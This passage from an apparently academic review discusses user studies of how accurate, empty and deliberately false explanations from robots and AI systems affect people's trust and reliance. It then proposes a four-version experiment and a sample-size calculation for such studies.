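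Five groups allow ten comparisons between pairs, and after a standard correction for that number, only the two strongest prediction results would remain significant. Edmonds and colleagues also treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but a person can confidently predict that a robot will fail. Every group saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so a higher trust rating wasn't a sign of better judgement.

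People can also be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with 189 people and no robot. Participants chose the ages at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, everyone saw the right answers, and two of the three groups also read comments from a software agent. For one fictional person, the informative comment was that the person would live long and should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The empty, or *placebic*, comment was that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run.

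Everyone then took a test without help. People who had read informative comments missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty comments and 2.87 after none. The informative comments were significantly better than the empty ones (p = 0.0025), but significantly better than no comments only when measured by the bonuses participants earned for accuracy. Yet the two groups with comments were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the practice session depended more on how well people did in the test than on which comments they had read.

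### Explanations that researchers made wrong on purpose

A false explanation can be worse than an empty one because it can lead the user to a wrong decision, not just waste her time. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024, presented at a conference in 2025) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each situation, the car drove identically and correctly, but its explanation came in three versions. For example, when the car braked for a crossing pedestrian, the accurate version gave the pedestrian as the reason. A second version gave a cyclist as the reason, and a third also misstated the action as merging right.

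Each participant saw all three versions of nine situations. The table gives average ratings out of 10, except in the last row.

| Response | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

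The fall in satisfaction suggests that people generally noticed the errors, although the researchers didn't ask them to identify any. People also lost confidence in the driving, which surprised the researchers because the car drove the same way in every version. But this reaction makes some sense, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake later. When an explanation wrongly described the car as doing something that would have caused an accident, satisfaction and confidence were each about half a point lower than for harmless errors.

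These errors were easy to spot because participants could see the pedestrian and had seen the accurate version. In the coffee arm's teaching layout, nothing visible contradicts the claim that the arm is protecting the laptop. When the errors concerned a robot's strategy, as in Zhang and colleagues' rescue study, people didn't reliably mark them. The car study also recorded only what participants said they would do, and they never had to ride in the car. Their average age was under 24.

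Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, found evidence that people may need a comparison to notice a false explanation. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who used a language model to help write headlines. The model's suggestions came with different kinds of explanation, some deliberately false. When participants rated each response separately, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and didn't differ significantly between the kinds of explanation (p = 0.60). When the same people ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations lower.

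A robot's user normally gets one explanation at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to her situation. However, the study involved no robot and relied on people's reports of their own trust. The explanations that Sharma and colleagues treated as truthful might also have misdescribed how the model chose its headlines. Comparison doesn't always help either. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw pairs of language-model answers, one objectively better, and they didn't always trust the better one more.

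### Trust when the robot may be mistaken

A user may follow a robot even when it contradicts her memory. For *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) filmed a Furhat, a robot with a talking head, as a family's health assistant. The robot reminded a fictional user to take medication at 4 p.m., but the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. In the high-transparency videos, the robot answered the user's doubts with a detailed explanation and records of its settings. In the low-transparency videos, it only stated the time. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. Each of the 176 participants watched one video and decided what they would do in the user's place.

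Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) followed the robot. The share was 63% with high transparency and 73% with low transparency, which is not a significant difference. But the explanation changed what people thought had happened. With low transparency, half thought the user had misremembered. With high transparency, only 22% thought so, and 35% suspected that someone else had changed the robot's information. Across both versions, about a third of the people who suspected such a change still followed the robot.

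The researchers interpret this as overtrust. But the videos never established the correct time, so following the robot wasn't necessarily a mistake. To measure overreliance, researchers need cases where they know the robot is wrong.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge written plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, though no robot carried them out. One planner used conventional search and was always right. The others used the language model GPT-4o, and half of the plans participants saw from them were wrong. Before learning whether a plan was correct, participants rated their trust in the conventional planner at 5.68 out of 7 and their trust in the basic language model at 3.97. Adding explanations to the language model's plans did not significantly change trust.

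In this study, trust depended more on correctness than on explanation. But after each plan from these two planners, the software told participants whether the plan was right. A user at home doesn't get this feedback, so she may take much longer to lose trust in a bad robot.

Participants judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly with explanations, compared with 1.52 without (p = 0.020). But they judged the explained plans after reading a verdict, such as "This plan is wrong because…", and the unexplained plans before seeing one, so the study can't show that explanations improved their judgement. Even after reading the verdict, they got about one in eight judgements wrong.

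### Measuring reliance

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali et al., 2025) distinguishes blind trust from *justified trust*, which requires the robot to be as capable as the user expects and to tell her enough to understand its behaviour. A trust questionnaire can't separate the two. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) therefore recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as whether people rely on the robot or follow its advice.

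People may not know how their trust has changed. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, asked people supervising a robot to do a second task at the same time. With this design, they detected changes in trust that participants did not report in the survey. The effect of an explanation also faded over repeated trials, so a single trial may overstate how much explanations matter in daily use.

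Researchers still use questionnaires to choose between explanations. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compares three designs this way and favours one. It reports detailed comparisons for four questionnaire items, but only the item on the explanation's completeness still showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

A decision gives better evidence. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), participants choose on every trial whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it remotely. On its own, the robot succeeds 75% of the time, and after a failure it offers an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. Participants' choices show how much they rely on the robot after each kind of message.

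Researchers also need to score whether each decision was right, because more reliance on the robot isn't always better. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a study that did this, in which people searched locations for threats with a robot that was either always right or had a faulty camera. With the faulty robot, people who received better explanations made better decisions.

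The timing of the questions matters too. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants waited for the robot's recommended answer before giving their own. A participant whose answer matched the robot's may have followed its advice or reached the same answer independently. Researchers could tell which by asking for answers both before and after the recommendation.

### A study with four versions

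A study can include all these measures and still use only accurate explanations, or never check whether its explanations are accurate. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots understand each other. None had examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning. The user studies by Merker and colleagues used only correct explanations.

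A sound study of the coffee arm would compare four versions. Participants would first watch the arm take its wide detour in the teaching layout, where the person sits behind the laptop. They would then receive one of these messages:

| Version | What the arm tells the participant |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Correct | "I keep the cup away from people. Laptops make no difference to my path." |
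| Plausible but wrong | "I keep the cup away from laptops. People make no difference to my path." |
| Uninformative | "I choose the path that scores best. My choice depends on what I learned." |

The three messages have the same number of words and all fit the detour. If participants do better with the correct message than with the uninformative one, the difference comes from its content rather than from simply receiving a message. Comparing the uninformative message with silence shows how much receiving any message reassures people. The wrong message shows how far a convincing error can mislead them.

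Each participant should see only one version. Someone who has caught one wrong explanation may distrust the next, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that side-by-side comparisons make people more critical than they would be at home.

Participants then predict the arm's path in layouts that did not appear in the demonstrations or the explanation. When the laptop is at the far end, the correct message implies that the arm will pass beside it, and the wrong message implies that the arm will go down the middle. If people who received the wrong message mostly choose the middle path, they believed it. If trust rises in all three groups that received a message, but predictions improve only in the group that received the correct one, the messages reassure people even when they don't inform them.

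To measure reliance, experimenters would ask participants to decide, for each new layout, whether to let the arm carry the cup or to carry it themselves. The arm would run in simulation, and half the deliveries would be safe and half unsafe. The invented results below show why the overall level of reliance isn't enough to tell whether participants understand what the arm has learned.

| Version | Safe deliveries left to the arm | Unsafe deliveries left to the arm | All deliveries left to the arm | Right decisions |
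|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Correct | 90% | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Plausible but wrong | 90% | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| Uninformative | 80% | 70% | 75% | 55% |

Here, people given the correct explanation rely on the arm as often as people given no explanation, but they are much better at choosing when to rely on it. People given the wrong explanation rely on the arm most often, and their decisions are no better than those of people given no explanation.

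The researchers should also ask participants whether the message was accurate, including those who received the correct one. If 50% of people reject the wrong message but 30% reject the correct one, much of the apparent detection is general suspicion. They should ask before participants see the arm in a new layout and again afterwards, to find out whether people notice the error only when the arm's behaviour contradicts the message.

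Finally, participants teach the arm, and the researchers test what it has learned in further layouts. The learning software must work the same way for every group, unlike in the study with the Franka arm.

### How many people the study needs

Several studies of robot explanations had only 12 participants, each of whom tried every version. To see what such a study can detect, suppose 12 people predict the arm's movements with and without an explanation. The researchers subtract each person's score without the explanation from their score with it. If the standard deviation of these differences is s, the standard error of their average is s/√12, or 0.29s.

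With 12 people, an average difference must be at least 2.20 standard errors, or 0.64 standard deviations, to be significant in a two-sided t-test at the usual 5% level. If the true effect were exactly this large, about half of all such studies would miss it because chance would push their averages below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the usual standard, the true effect must be about 0.88 standard errors larger, which adds 0.25 standard deviations and brings the total to 0.89.

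Suppose the test has 20 questions and s is 4. The study can reliably detect an improvement only if the explanation adds at least 3.6 correct answers on average. An improvement of two correct answers could still be useful, but the study has only about a 35% chance of detecting it.

A study of 12 people can provide good evidence of a large effect, such as the improvement in the learned reward when the Franka robot named the uncertain feature. But if it finds no significant difference in workload or preference, there may still be a moderate one. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a study of 12 people will find it significant only when chance makes it look more than twice as large.

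The table shows how many participants are needed for an 80% chance of detecting effects of different sizes. For separate groups, the standard deviation is that of people's scores, not of the differences between each person's own scores.

| True effect in standard deviations | Each person tries both versions | Two separate groups, people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 64 |
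| 0.3 | 90 | 176 |

By this calculation, a study with 20 people per group, the minimum Narayan suggested, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger. With 40 per group, it could detect effects of about 0.6. The medicine-bottle study, with groups of 30, could reliably detect effects of about 0.7.

Chen and colleagues' results show how uncertain small studies can be. Compared with the basic language model, accuracy was 0.24 higher with the conventional planner and also 0.24 higher when the language model's plans came with explanations. The first difference was not significant (p = 0.071), but the second was (p = 0.020). The researchers suspect that a larger sample would have made the first result clearer.

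The four-version study needs more people because it uses separate groups and makes several comparisons. It needs about 86 people per group, or 344 in total, assuming three planned comparisons, a standard correction for multiple tests and an expected effect of 0.5 standard deviations. Running a study of this size is feasible online with simulated movements. A smaller study with a real arm could then check whether the largest effects also appear when people stand next to the robot.
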